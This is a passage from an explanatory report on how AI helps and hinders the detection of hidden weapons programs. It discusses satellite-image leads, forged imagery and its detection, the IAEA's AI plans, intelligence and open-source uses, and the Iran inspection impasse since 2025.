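AI helps much less in deciding what to do about the 14 leads that remain. The second check makes the search usable because inspectors could visit 14 places but not a thousand, though they would still need permission to enter. The number of leads is also weak evidence of whether the country has a hidden program. A guilty country with five sites produces about 14 leads and an innocent one about 10, and chance alone moves the number of false alarms up or down by about three. If the guilty country disguises its sites well,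 its total falls to about 11.

The table's third row comes from a real experiment. To remove false alarms, Cannaday's team trained more software to look for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles at each candidate location. This kept all 16 real sites and cut the false ones from 338 to 39, so about 12 percent of the false ones remained. That is well above the 1 percent in the example, probably in part because both steps used the same kind of satellite picture, and a place that one program wrongly flags as a missile site may well be flagged by another. The team also tried more than 200 combinations of methods and reported the best results for the same 16 sites, so the improvement might be smaller in a new area.

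### Papers, news and trade records

Second checks often have to come from documents. The IAEA already runs software that collects open publications from the web, and its analysts search them for work that a state has not declared. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, point out that keyword searches find only documents containing the chosen terms. The agency has built prototypes that rank new documents by likely relevance and sort them by the stage of nuclear fuel production they concern. A special issue of the *ESARDA Bulletin* (2021), a European safeguards journal, covered NukeLM, a language model adapted to nuclear and energy texts, and AJAX, which answers analysts' questions.

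Newer language models are much better at processing text, but they can invent facts. Parada and colleagues recommend having the software retrieve passages from a trusted library before it answers, so an analyst can see what the answer is based on. They say this only partly solves the problem.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* tests a narrower skill, picking out locations from open-source text. Ambiguous place names, vague descriptions and misinformation all reduced accuracy. The Argonne team concluded that the models could speed up the work considerably but that people had to check their output against authoritative maps and other data. If a model confused two towns with the same name, inspectors might request access to an innocent factory.

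These experiments use published text. Scientists in secret programs usually don't publish the secret part of their work, so software can mainly find related material, such as their earlier research. A halt in publication can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying articles on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it. Software could look for such gaps across thousands of researchers, although people also stop publishing because they retire or move into industry.

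Trade records might be more valuable, but they are harder to use in a fair test because customs offices and companies rarely release them and few illegal purchases are known. Software that learns from the Khan network's shipments might recognise that network but miss others. The news-reading pilot study that Montgomery described found that even the visible cases aren't always easy to detect.

### Several sensors at a test facility

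The US Department of Energy has paid for experiments that combine many kinds of measurement. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *ADAPD*, about a research program on proliferation detection, explains why one kind is seldom enough. Analysing a single stream of physical data can characterise a known weapons activity with high confidence, but it can't cover enough ground or work fast enough to detect a discreet program early. Jim Brase, who manages the research program, wants to combine every potential clue in one detection scheme.

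The MINOS project tested part of this idea at Oak Ridge, around a research reactor and the neighbouring plant that processes radioactive material. Researchers installed a network of 12 multi-sensor platforms and trained software to detect whether the reactor was operating. In another analysis they estimated its power level with a typical error of 3.5 percent, and the error shrank as they added more kinds of sensor. The reactor was not hidden, and the researchers trained the software on periods when they knew the true power level. A later campaign took similar measurements at a reactor in Idaho to learn whether the methods work elsewhere.

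Combining data may matter most when each signal is weak. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations (2016)* covers a scenario in which somebody diverts highly enriched uranium and two data streams each rise only slightly. A method that analysed the streams together could detect the diversion without a long delay, but methods that analysed them separately could not. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a hidden program, but the researchers constructed the scenario.

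A serious doubt about all such results is whether the software would work in a new place. *Using machine learning to automate seismoacoustic process monitoring* (2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, describes software trained to recognise the operation of a machine that chops up spent fuel from its sound and ground vibration. When researchers tested the best models on sensors not used in training, precision was 53 to 69 percent, meaning that 31 to 47 percent of the alarms were false. Recall, the share of real events that the software caught, ranged from 53 to 86 percent. Nobody was trying to muffle or imitate the machine. If a change of sensors alone has this much effect, a plant in another country with unfamiliar equipment could be considerably harder to monitor.

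### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Seismologists have a similar problem telling small underground explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes on the surrounding rock in all directions, while an earthquake usually comes from two blocks of rock sliding past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of seismic waves. Small events are harder to tell apart, which was already an obstacle in the test ban talks of 1963.

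Seismologists have trained neural networks to tell quarry blasts from earthquakes. Regional seismic networks record many of both every year, and analysts label them, so this task has far more training data than the search for secret plants. The models' scores measure agreement with those labels, including the analysts' mistakes. The blasts are also commercial and nobody tried to conceal them, unlike nuclear tests, which are few and come mostly from a handful of known test sites. Software that classified quarry blasts well would still face a base-rate problem, because almost every small event it examined would be innocent.

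A nuclear test comes too late for timely detection of a weapons program, so better sorting could be more useful for noticing the conventional explosives tests that weapons designers may carry out earlier. However, mines and ordinary armies also set off explosives.

### When an accusation may follow

Software that is accurate enough to sort leads may still be far from accurate enough to support an accusation. An analyst who follows a bad lead loses an hour, but a government that makes a false accusation can lose its credibility or start a crisis.

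A detector's confidence score is easy to misread. Cannaday's team kept only image tiles that scored at least 0.9 out of 1, yet only 16 of the resulting 354 locations were real missile sites. A diplomat who heard that the software was "90 percent confident" in a site would have overestimated the chance that it was real about twentyfold. The scores were misleading because missile sites were much more common in the training set than in the area searched.

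A detection model can also give correct answers for the wrong reasons. Real pictures of nuclear equipment are scarce, so Gastelum, Shead and Marshall (2023), in *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, built a set of real and computer-generated images of uranium hexafluoride containers, which enrichment plants use. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards*, cites their warning that a model may learn features unrelated to the target. It might, for example, learn the lighting of the artificial pictures or the type of yard where the containers usually stand. A model that learned the yard could score well until it was tested on images of a different kind of yard. Deliberately forged inputs are a further danger.

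Elliott's team applied methods that try to explain the software's output, and called them a critical source of transparency. These methods commonly highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result. That can expose an obvious error, such as software responding to a car park, but it doesn't prove that the conclusion is correct, because software can respond to a cooling tower and still misidentify the plant's purpose.

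Somebody also has to choose how many false alarms to accept. In the missile study, a stricter setting cut the false sites from 39 to 11 but also removed one of the 16 real ones. Missing one missile site may be acceptable, but missing one enrichment plant could mean missing the whole program. Kim asks who would set the standard for an international inspectorate. States without nuclear weapons already regard the NPT as unfair, and may object to more intrusive software while the five recognised nuclear powers make little progress on disarmament. Their objection would be stronger if the software worked better in some countries than in others, which is quite possible when training data from most countries are missing. Parada and colleagues note that the IAEA must show its methods are technically sound and unbiased.

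One remedy is to treat the software's output only as a suggestion about where to look. In 1993 the IAEA's board saw photographs of North Korea's buried waste site and could judge them for itself. If AI had picked those photographs out of thousands, the board could still have judged them without knowing how the software chose them.

This works when the lead ends in something people can see or measure. It works less well for the kind of detection Livermore's researchers consider necessary to catch a program early, which combines many faint clues, none of them convincing alone. If the evidence is forty small statistical oddities in shipping, staffing and heat data, there may be no photograph to show the board. Governments would then have to trust the method, or wait for firmer evidence and lose the time that early detection was meant to gain.

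## Tests and cases of AI-made false evidence

The detectors in those tests worked on genuine data, but a state hiding a weapons program may supply false data. Forgery is the easiest part of concealment to test, because researchers can make fakes and count how many get past people or software. Most published tests use satellite images, photographs or documents.

### How often people are fooled

In 2021 a University of Washington team assembled 8,064 satellite images, some genuine and some AI-made blends of Tacoma, Seattle and Beijing. The researchers wrote that they could hardly tell the two apart by eye (Defense One, 2021).

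In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann, 2024), four people judged whether 836 overhead images of ordinary American land were real. They accepted 57 percent of the most successful kind of fake as real and rejected 25 percent of the genuine images as fake. Both figures are rough because there were only four raters.

*Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, tested fake images of nuclear power plants. In the study, 447 people rated each image's realism from 1 to 5. Genuine images averaged 3.75 and the best fakes 3.50. The fakes scored much lower on consistency. Other participants saw four fakes that were supposed to show the same plant and rated the match at only 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5.

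Several companies photograph a real plant from many angles over many years, so a good fake would have to be consistent with all those images. The study used an image generator from 2022, and newer tools avoid part of the problem by altering a genuine image, which keeps most of the site correct.

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US government intelligence analysts. Before training, the analysts correctly classified 72 percent of images as real or fake, about the same as members of the public in earlier work. A 30-minute lesson raised this by 9 percentage points, mostly because they called fewer genuine photographs fake. The images showed people, so the lesson might not help with satellite images.

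Invoices and photographs of equipment are closer to what a false declaration would need. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in legal disputes, including receipts, and made 1,200 AI counterparts. The 136 participants judged images correctly 64.8 percent of the time overall, but did no better than chance on fakes from the two strongest generators.

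Four AI models given the same task never called a genuine photograph fake, but they caught only 5.9 percent of the fakes from the hardest generator. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so asking a second model added little. People's errors were largely unrelated to the models', which is a good reason to use both people and models.

Written text contains even fewer signs that AI made it. OpenAI withdrew its detector of AI-written text in 2023, after reporting that the tool caught only 26 percent of such text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. Even a perfect detector wouldn't help inspectors much, because an honest government may well use a language model to draft its declaration. Inspectors need to know whether the contents are true.

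### How often software catches fakes

Software can detect fakes very well when they resemble its training examples. *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) compared two kinds of neural network on about 138,000 satellite images, and the better one was right 95 percent of the time. The training and test images came from the same two collections.

In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a new collection of 18,410 images from more varied sources and tested five detectors on it. Detectors trained on one of Yerzhanuly's two collections were right only 45 to 77 percent of the time on the new images, where guessing would give 50 percent.

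The five detectors improved after training on the new collection, scoring 65 to 99 percent on familiar kinds of image and 69 to 82 percent when both the genuine images and the fakes came from sources they had not seen. Inspectors would usually face the second situation, because a forger would be unlikely to choose a generator that the detectors had been trained on.

The best detector in that harder test caught 72 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged 7 percent of genuine images. If five of the roughly 2,800 satellite images that the IAEA bought in 2025 had been forged, this detector would have caught three or four and flagged about 196 genuine ones, so about one warning in 55 would have been correct.

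A forger may also change only part of an image, for example to remove a building. Arndt and colleagues measured how precisely software could mark the altered area, on a scale where 1 is perfect. One program scored 0.95 on the image collection it had trained on and 0.27 on theirs. It reached 0.80 after training on their images, but some kinds of edit remained hard to find.

AI-made documents seem to be even harder to detect. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) introduces a test set of 27,000 AI-made document images. Existing detectors did substantially worse on these than on AI-made pictures of ordinary scenes produced in the same way.

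These forgers were not trying to beat a detector. In a George Washington University dissertation, *Classification of Deepfake Satellite Images Containing Adversarial Perturbations using Machine Learning*, Jutras (2025) reports that fakes altered to evade detection software fooled it every time. A more robust detector cut their success rate to 1 percent in some cases. Bo Zhao, the geographer who led the University of Washington study, still expects detectors that look for visual flaws to become less reliable as fakes improve.

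### Fakes in circulation in 2025 and 2026

*False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran* (Tuquero, 2025) describes how AI-made images spread alongside old footage and video game clips after the United States attacked three Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025. One widely shared post misled people without AI by presenting a genuine satellite image of an Iranian missile plant as a damaged Israeli research institute, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025).

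Fakes were much more common in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The New York Times counted more than 110 AI-made images and videos in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral*.

The best-documented fake is a pair of satellite images that the Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike. The post drew more than 950,000 views. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the "before" image was a Google Earth picture of an American base in Bahrain from February 2025, with every vehicle in the same place. In the "after" image, buildings had changed shape. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reported that Google's software also detected the hidden watermark added to images made with the company's AI.

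Genuine satellite images later showed that Iran had damaged the Bahrain base, so the fake image supported a claim that was partly true. Whether an image is genuine therefore does not settle whether the claim it supports is true.

Other satellite images exposed some of the fakes. After an attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, in January 2026, news reports carried an image with AI-made smoke and fire. The satellite company Vantor had photographed the airport that day and could show that the image was altered and was not of the Niamey airport. Stephen Wood of Vantor told SpaceNews in *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* that so many satellites now collect images that a fake is easy to point out.

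Fact-checkers need other images to compare with a suspected fake, but during the war with Iran many commercial providers limited public access to their sharpest ones. Most of these fakes also concerned places that many people were watching, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

Making such fakes briefly became much easier on 30 July 2026, when Google added a tool to Google Earth that let users alter satellite views by typing a request. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, told NPR (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026) that the tool refused none of his requests, which included a nuclear plant in Iran. A researcher at the Federation of American Scientists used the tool to add a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one.

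Google withdrew the tool the next day. It said the images carried a watermark and that other Google Earth users could not see them, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). A watermark is useful only if people check for it, and Google's doesn't cover images made with other companies' software.

### What a state would have to forge to deceive inspectors

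No state is publicly confirmed to have used AI to deceive weapons inspectors. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarises a January 2025 meeting with 30 outside experts in Vienna, lists deepfakes as a danger but gives no example. Parada and colleagues also treat forged satellite images as a possibility, and note that a state could use them to hide its own work or incriminate a rival.

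The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The IAEA keeps most of what it learns from states confidential, a successful forgery would stay unknown, and the best tools are very recent.

Inspectors have dealt with forgeries made without AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Western governments had documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The IAEA received copies that February and told the Security Council within weeks that they were not authentic. One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director, later credited "google searches and common sense" for the finding.

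A language model could have corrected the minister's name in the forged Niger documents, but it could not have changed the records of the foreign companies that ran Niger's uranium mines. A false declaration has the same weakness, because the state controls only some of the evidence that inspectors will compare with it.

| Evidence | What the state controls | What AI could do for a forger |
|---|---|---|
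| New declaration | All of it | Make it detailed and consistent |
| Past reports | Nothing now, since inspectors have copies | Help the new declaration agree with them |
| Plant records | Those that inspectors have not yet copied | Make false entries more believable |
| Material measurements | The material, but not the inspectors' instruments or laboratories | Very little |
| Trade partners' records | Only the copies at home | Very little, unless the partner helps |
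| Satellite images | What is on the ground, but not other countries' cameras | Help cast doubt on them |
| People's accounts | Officials and staff at home, but not defectors | Keep official answers consistent |

AI helps a state most in faking the records it writes itself. But this help could also expose the state, because a more detailed story gives inspectors more facts to check against measurements and foreign records.

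The IAEA's surveillance cameras at declared sites sit in housings that reveal tampering, and they attach a digital signature to what they record. The signature is a code calculated from the image with a secret key. If somebody alters the image, the code no longer matches, however convincing the result looks. Inspectors can therefore rely on a check that is extremely hard to defeat, instead of judging whether a picture looks real, which people and software often get wrong.

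Seals work in a similar way. Each has a unique pattern or electronic identity that inspectors record in advance, and they later examine the seal itself, so even a perfect fake picture of an intact seal would not deceive them. Inspectors also take their own samples, which the agency sends to laboratories in several countries without telling them where the material came from. To deceive the laboratories, a state would have to change the material itself, not just a document about it. In 1992, sampling contradicted North Korea's first declaration.

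A valid signature shows that nobody altered a recording, but inspectors still have to compare the recording's contents with measurements and plant records. Signatures also can't stop a state from withholding data. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras, which left a gap in the record without any forgery. The gap was obvious, however, and other governments could respond to it.

The best-known case of false readings at a nuclear plant, the Stuxnet computer worm, did not involve AI. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010 and was designed to show the plant's operators normal readings while the machines ran at harmful speeds. Independent instruments keep inspectors from depending on a single stream of data as those operators did.

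Forgery could matter more at undeclared sites, where the IAEA has no cameras or seals and has to rely on satellite images, open sources and tips. The best protection there is knowing where an image came from. Established satellite companies supply a record of which satellite took an image, when, and who has handled it since. Luke Fischer of the image marketplace SkyFi told SpaceNews that analysts can also check whether the satellite was overhead at the stated time.

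A government might pressure the supplier instead. States have long asked for sensitive sites to be hidden on maps, and a Swedish agency once covered a government headquarters with painted trees and fields. Crude changes tend to attract attention. When the Russian mapping service Yandex blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey, it revealed where they were. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) warns that AI could make such changes much harder to notice. It says they would probably mislead open-source analysts who depend on public maps, but not another country's military intelligence.

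### When genuine evidence is dismissed as fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty government is also more likely to be believed when it calls a genuine image fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. Jake Godin of Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, told NPR that he expects governments to call genuine satellite images fake more often.

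Governments were dismissing evidence as fake before AI. For years Iran called documents about its past weapons work forgeries. The IAEA did not publish its judgement until 2011, when it said the information was, overall, credible.

Some test results suggest how a government might succeed in discrediting a genuine image. Before training, the intelligence analysts whom Kamali and colleagues tested mistook about a third of genuine photographs for AI-made ones. One of the detectors at Oak Ridge rejected 46 percent of genuine satellite images from unfamiliar sources. The government could probably find some program that classified the image as fake.

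Fakes reduce the value of genuine evidence even when nobody lies about it. Suppose analysts see a 10 percent chance that a building hides an enrichment plant. If the plant exists, there is a 30 percent chance that somebody leaks a genuine photograph of it. An anonymous photograph of centrifuges inside the building then appears online. If convincing fakes appear for only 0.3 percent of buildings, the photograph raises the chance of a plant to 92 percent. If fakes appear for 10 percent of buildings, it raises the chance to only 29 percent.

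The accused government gains most from this, particularly if it only has to persuade a few members of the Security Council to wait. Open-source investigators lose most, along with defectors who have only photographs to support their accounts. Countries without their own satellites also lose, because they depend on images from others. Innocent governments gain something too, since other states may be slower to believe forged evidence like the Niger documents.

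Fakes have become easier to make, but signed recordings and physical samples keep their value as evidence because they are no easier to forge than before. If a government now dismissed satellite images like those of North Korea's waste site as AI-made, the strongest response would be to send inspectors there, but a guilty state can still refuse to let them in.

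## AI in use by inspectors, intelligence agencies and open-source investigators

Inspectors, intelligence agencies and private researchers were all using AI by late 2026. Almost every use they have made public involves sorting material faster. As far as is publicly known, none has yet credited AI with discovering a hidden nuclear, biological or chemical program.

### What the IAEA uses now

IAEA staff use AI to review camera footage from declared sites. They also use it to find and rank news reports, scientific papers and other public documents that may be relevant to a state's nuclear work. The summary of the IAEA's January 2025 workshop reports gains from AI in both jobs but gives no figures. Published accuracy scores come from tests, so outsiders don't know how often the software overlooks something important in daily use.

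Ranking documents carries this kind of risk. An analyst who reads from the top of the list soon notices irrelevant documents, but never sees a relevant one that the software put near the bottom. The agency could estimate how many relevant documents it misses by having somebody read a random sample of the low-ranked ones. If one document in a sample of 500 were relevant, and there were 10,000 low-ranked documents in total, the best estimate would be that 20 of them were relevant. With only one find, though, the true number could be anything from 1 to about 110.

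The workshop's summary says that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". Part of the experts' reasoning was that language models will inevitably invent plausible answers at times and that AI does not distinguish correlation from causation. Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, so this part of their reasoning may be out of date.

The other part has held up better. The IAEA has to defend its conclusions to its board and to the state concerned, and wants people to stay in control of them. Even if a model were very accurate, a government could still ask who had accused it and on what evidence. The experts advised the agency to start with small, well-defined tasks, to prefer simple models where they work as well as large ones, and to build its own tests for satellite image software.

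Judging by the workload, AI seems to help the agency most at present with reviewing camera footage. If all of its nearly 1,400 cameras ran throughout the year, they would record about 12 million hours, or some 45,000 hours for each of its 275 core inspectors. Nobody could watch all of that, so software has to choose what people see. The agency bought more than 2,800 satellite images in 2025, or about eight a day, which analysts can examine by eye. Deciding which places to buy images of is harder.

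AI saves the IAEA the most time at plants that states have already declared. It could help more with undeclared sites if the agency could afford images of whole regions for software to search, but inspectors would then have to deal with false alarms.

### The IAEA's plans and who pays for them

The IAEA's January 2026 priorities include SGAi, an initiative in which the safeguards department will identify uses for AI, deploy it and write rules for it. Another initiative, SGLake, is meant to bring data from the department's many sources onto one secure platform.

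SGLake may matter more than any single AI tool, because software can't detect that an invoice contradicts a measurement if they are stored in separate systems. Scattered records similarly obscured the pattern in Iraq's purchases.

The department also wants to process documents in many languages on a network with no internet connection. States give the IAEA confidential information, so its staff can't paste it into a commercial chatbot. They need models that run on the agency's own computers, which makes adopting AI slower and more expensive than it is for an ordinary office.

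The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but new capabilities depend heavily on voluntary contributions of money, staff and equipment. Twenty-three states, including all five recognised nuclear powers, and the European Commission run programs to provide this support. The agency is also exploring a fund that could accept contributions from private companies.

Voluntary support gives inspectors expertise that they couldn't otherwise afford. But it also makes long projects vulnerable, because a donor can stop paying when its government changes. A state that already distrusts the agency may also object to software that a rival government or its companies paid for.

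The department lists 17 capabilities for which it most needs outside help. Several concern AI or the data it depends on, including analytical tools, automation and staff training. The agency labels only two of the 17 as capabilities for detecting undeclared material and activities, and both involve laboratory analysis of samples. Some jobs where AI might help expose hidden work, such as tracking nuclear trade and noticing changes in large volumes of data, appear only in the longer list. The ranking partly reflects what outsiders can provide, so it doesn't prove that the department cares less about these jobs, but it does suggest that AI's first large benefits will be in efficiency.

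The IAEA held its four-yearly safeguards symposium in Vienna from 9 to 12 November 2026. Its *Scientific Programme* included topics on deploying AI, managing AI tools throughout their working life, and AI as a technology that could undermine safeguards. Reports from the meeting mostly covered other subjects. Xinhua's account of the opening lists closer work with industry, training for national authorities and new equipment as progress since 2022. WAM's *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear non-proliferation at IAEA Safeguards Symposium* (2026) describes how the Emirati regulator has digitised its accounting for nuclear material. Neither account reports how well any AI tool has worked in live inspections.

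### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies have far more data than the IAEA and much less obligation to explain how they use it. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said his agency would need eight million analysts to examine by hand all the commercial satellite imagery it expected over the next 20 years. The Pentagon had just started Project Maven, which uses machine learning to pick out objects in drone video and other images. Cardillo's agency later took over much of that work. In 2025 Frank Whitworth, then its director, said the agency had begun issuing some intelligence products that no person had worked on.

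The CIA has built Osiris, a language-model tool that summarises public and commercially available information. By 2024 thousands of analysts across the American intelligence agencies were using it. Its use resembles the IAEA's document ranking, but on a much larger scale.

Few public statements about intelligence agencies' use of AI concern foreign weapons programs. In 2018 news reports described a secret Pentagon effort to use AI to find mobile missile launchers and anticipate launches. An early version focused on North Korea. In June 2025 an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had helped sort large amounts of data when Israel was choosing people and sites in Iran to attack. In both cases the agencies already knew that the weapons or the program existed and wanted to locate particular parts, which is easier than discovering an undeclared program.

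Outsiders can check almost none of these claims. An agency may publicise a success, but it rarely says how many false leads its analysts followed, and it has good reason to hide its misses. Measuring how much AI improves detection would require comparing analysts who had AI with similar analysts who did not, on cases where the truth later came out. Agencies may have run such comparisons in secret, but public sources mostly describe what the tools do and offer hardly any evidence of how well they work.

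Processing more data doesn't necessarily reveal what a government intends. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies still judged Iran not to be building a nuclear weapon. Israel attacked in June, saying that Iran was close to one, and President Trump said Gabbard was wrong. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether AI influenced either judgement. The dispute was partly about what a few Iranian leaders had decided, and images of buildings are weak evidence of that.

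The American government still offers to pay human sources. In November 2026, according to the Iranian newspaper Javan, a journalist asked Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director, about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. Grossi declined to comment on the offer but said the most credible information came from inspectors using their legal powers. Rewards are an old method, and the offer doesn't prove that American analysts are short of leads, but it fits the older record, in which human sources exposed most hidden programs.

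### Open-source investigators

Open-source investigators usually publish their images and methods, so others can check their findings and whether AI helped. In one of their best results with AI, a team led by Jaeyoon Park of Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks fishing fleets, reported in 2020 that more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin had fished in North Korean waters in 2017. This probably violated UN Security Council sanctions imposed over North Korea's weapons.

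Most of the ships did not broadcast their positions. The team trained a neural network to recognise trawlers working in pairs in satellite images, and compared the results with radar and images of lights at night. The task suited AI because there were hundreds of similar boats to learn from. The work exposed a source of income for North Korea, which matters to a weapons program, but this is a different task from finding a secret plant.

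People searching by eye made the best-known recent discovery. In 2021 Decker Eveleth, working with Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, found about 120 missile silos under construction near the Chinese city of Yumen. He searched commercial satellite images of the desert and recognised the silos because they resembled earlier ones at a Chinese training site. Within weeks Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second silo field.

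China is a recognised nuclear power, so building the silos did not breach the NPT, but its government had not announced them. Software could probably have found the later field as fast as people did, since by then it would have had more than a hundred examples. Eveleth also needed an example to work from, and none would exist for the first secret enrichment plant of a new type.

Some discoveries don't require images. In 2021, Foeke Postma of Bellingcat used ordinary online searches for terms soldiers use and found that American soldiers who guarded nuclear weapons in Europe had put details of their work on public flashcard websites. Language models could run such searches in dozens of languages, and this may be where they help small research groups most. The groups would still depend on people accidentally publishing sensitive information.

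AI and satellite images are also useful for monitoring known sites. AI helped a Stanford team study activity at North Korea's Pyongsan mine. According to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, CNN used satellite images to find that Iran had reopened 50 of the 69 tunnel entrances that the United States and Israel had bombed at 18 underground missile bases. Anybody with the same images could repeat the count, but they couldn't learn from it how many missiles were inside.

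All of this work depends on satellite companies that may stop selling images. The US government can order American companies to limit what they collect or sell for national security reasons. Between 1997 and 2020, American law also limited them to less detailed images of Israel than of other places. In March 2025, Washington temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government had bought. Most recently, many companies limited access to their images during the 2026 war with Iran.

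Restrictions of this kind cause particular problems for AI. Software that looks for changes compares new images with a regular series of older ones. If a group loses several weeks of images, it can't tell exactly when a building appeared during that time, and its software may flag everything that changed in the gap. If the group has only coarser images, the software may also miss things it was trained to recognise in sharp ones.

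Limits on public access to satellite images mainly weaken the journalists and researchers who might contradict a government's account, while the government remains much better informed. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites, and the IAEA used commercial images to identify damage at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant on 3 March 2026, three days after the war began.

### Iran since June 2025

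Iran is a case where inspectors have images but no access. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment plants, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the attacks began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. If enriched further, the estimated total would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons by the agency's usual measure.

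The IAEA can no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran has, in what form, or where it is. It aims to detect any diversion of this type of material within a month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). By mid-November 2026, its check of the material was about 16 months overdue.

On 6 February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 percent. It asked to visit as soon as possible. Iran replied the same day that normal safeguards were untenable in the circumstances. AI might have detected the traffic sooner, but Iran would have given the same reply.

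After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, the agency saw no more movement at Isfahan or Natanz, according to a diplomatic source quoted in an AFP report carried by Space War. The lack of traffic is also ambiguous, because the uranium may be under rubble or Iran may have moved some of it before anyone was watching closely.

| Place | What commercial images showed in 2026 | What the IAEA still needs to learn inside |
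|---|---|---|
| Isfahan tunnel complex | Regular vehicles at an entrance before the second war | Whether the enriched uranium is still there |
| Natanz enrichment plants | Activity of unknown purpose, then damaged entrance buildings | The state of the machines and the uranium |
| Fordow enrichment plant | Activity of unknown purpose | The state of the machines and the uranium |
| Khondab heavy water plant | Severe damage | Little, since the damage was visible from above |
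| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Nothing that identifies it | Where it is and whether it holds uranium |

The last row is the strangest because Iran has declared the new enrichment plant, yet inspectors can check it no better than an undeclared one. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel's attack began that morning. The IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels.

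AI could give modest help in finding a hidden enrichment plant in Iran. Analysts could use it to search years of images, purchases and construction records and rank the possible sites, so that inspectors knew where to go first. It couldn't tell them whether a hall deep inside a mountain holds working centrifuges. Analysts would also struggle to estimate how many centrifuges Iran could install, because in February 2021 inspectors lost access to the workshops that make the parts.

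Inspectors' access has also narrowed. Between the two wars, Iran let them into 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the first attacks had spared. The other was a power station in the early stages of construction. After the second war began, they visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station, and Grossi said in November that they were still inspecting nowhere else.

Even a political settlement would not restore everything the inspectors knew. In June 2026 an American-Iranian memorandum provided for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Matthew Sharp, a former White House official, explained in RFE/RL's *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026) that if inspectors measure the uranium before Iran dilutes it, they can easily calculate what they should find afterwards. If Iran dilutes it first, he said, they would struggle to work out how much there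 had been, and some could remain hidden. Software can do the calculation instantly, but only if someone has measured the uranium before dilution.

Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Details of what had survived, and where, could help an attacker. This fear makes states reluctant to admit monitors, but Iran's is unusually strong and would be reasonable even if it had nothing to hide.

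Grossi replies that Iran's legal duties do not depend on the removal of threats, and that inspectors can take its security concerns into account. He has asked for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. The United States had earlier bombed the sites that it wanted inspectors to see.

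### The disputed Chinese test of 2020

Unlike in Iran, where the missing evidence is inaccessible, there may never have been enough evidence to settle a dispute over an alleged Chinese nuclear test. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. The American delegation put his remarks on the official record of the Conference on Disarmament (2026). *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that he also said China was preparing for larger tests. ThePrint reported his claim that China had weakened the seismic signal to hide its testing.

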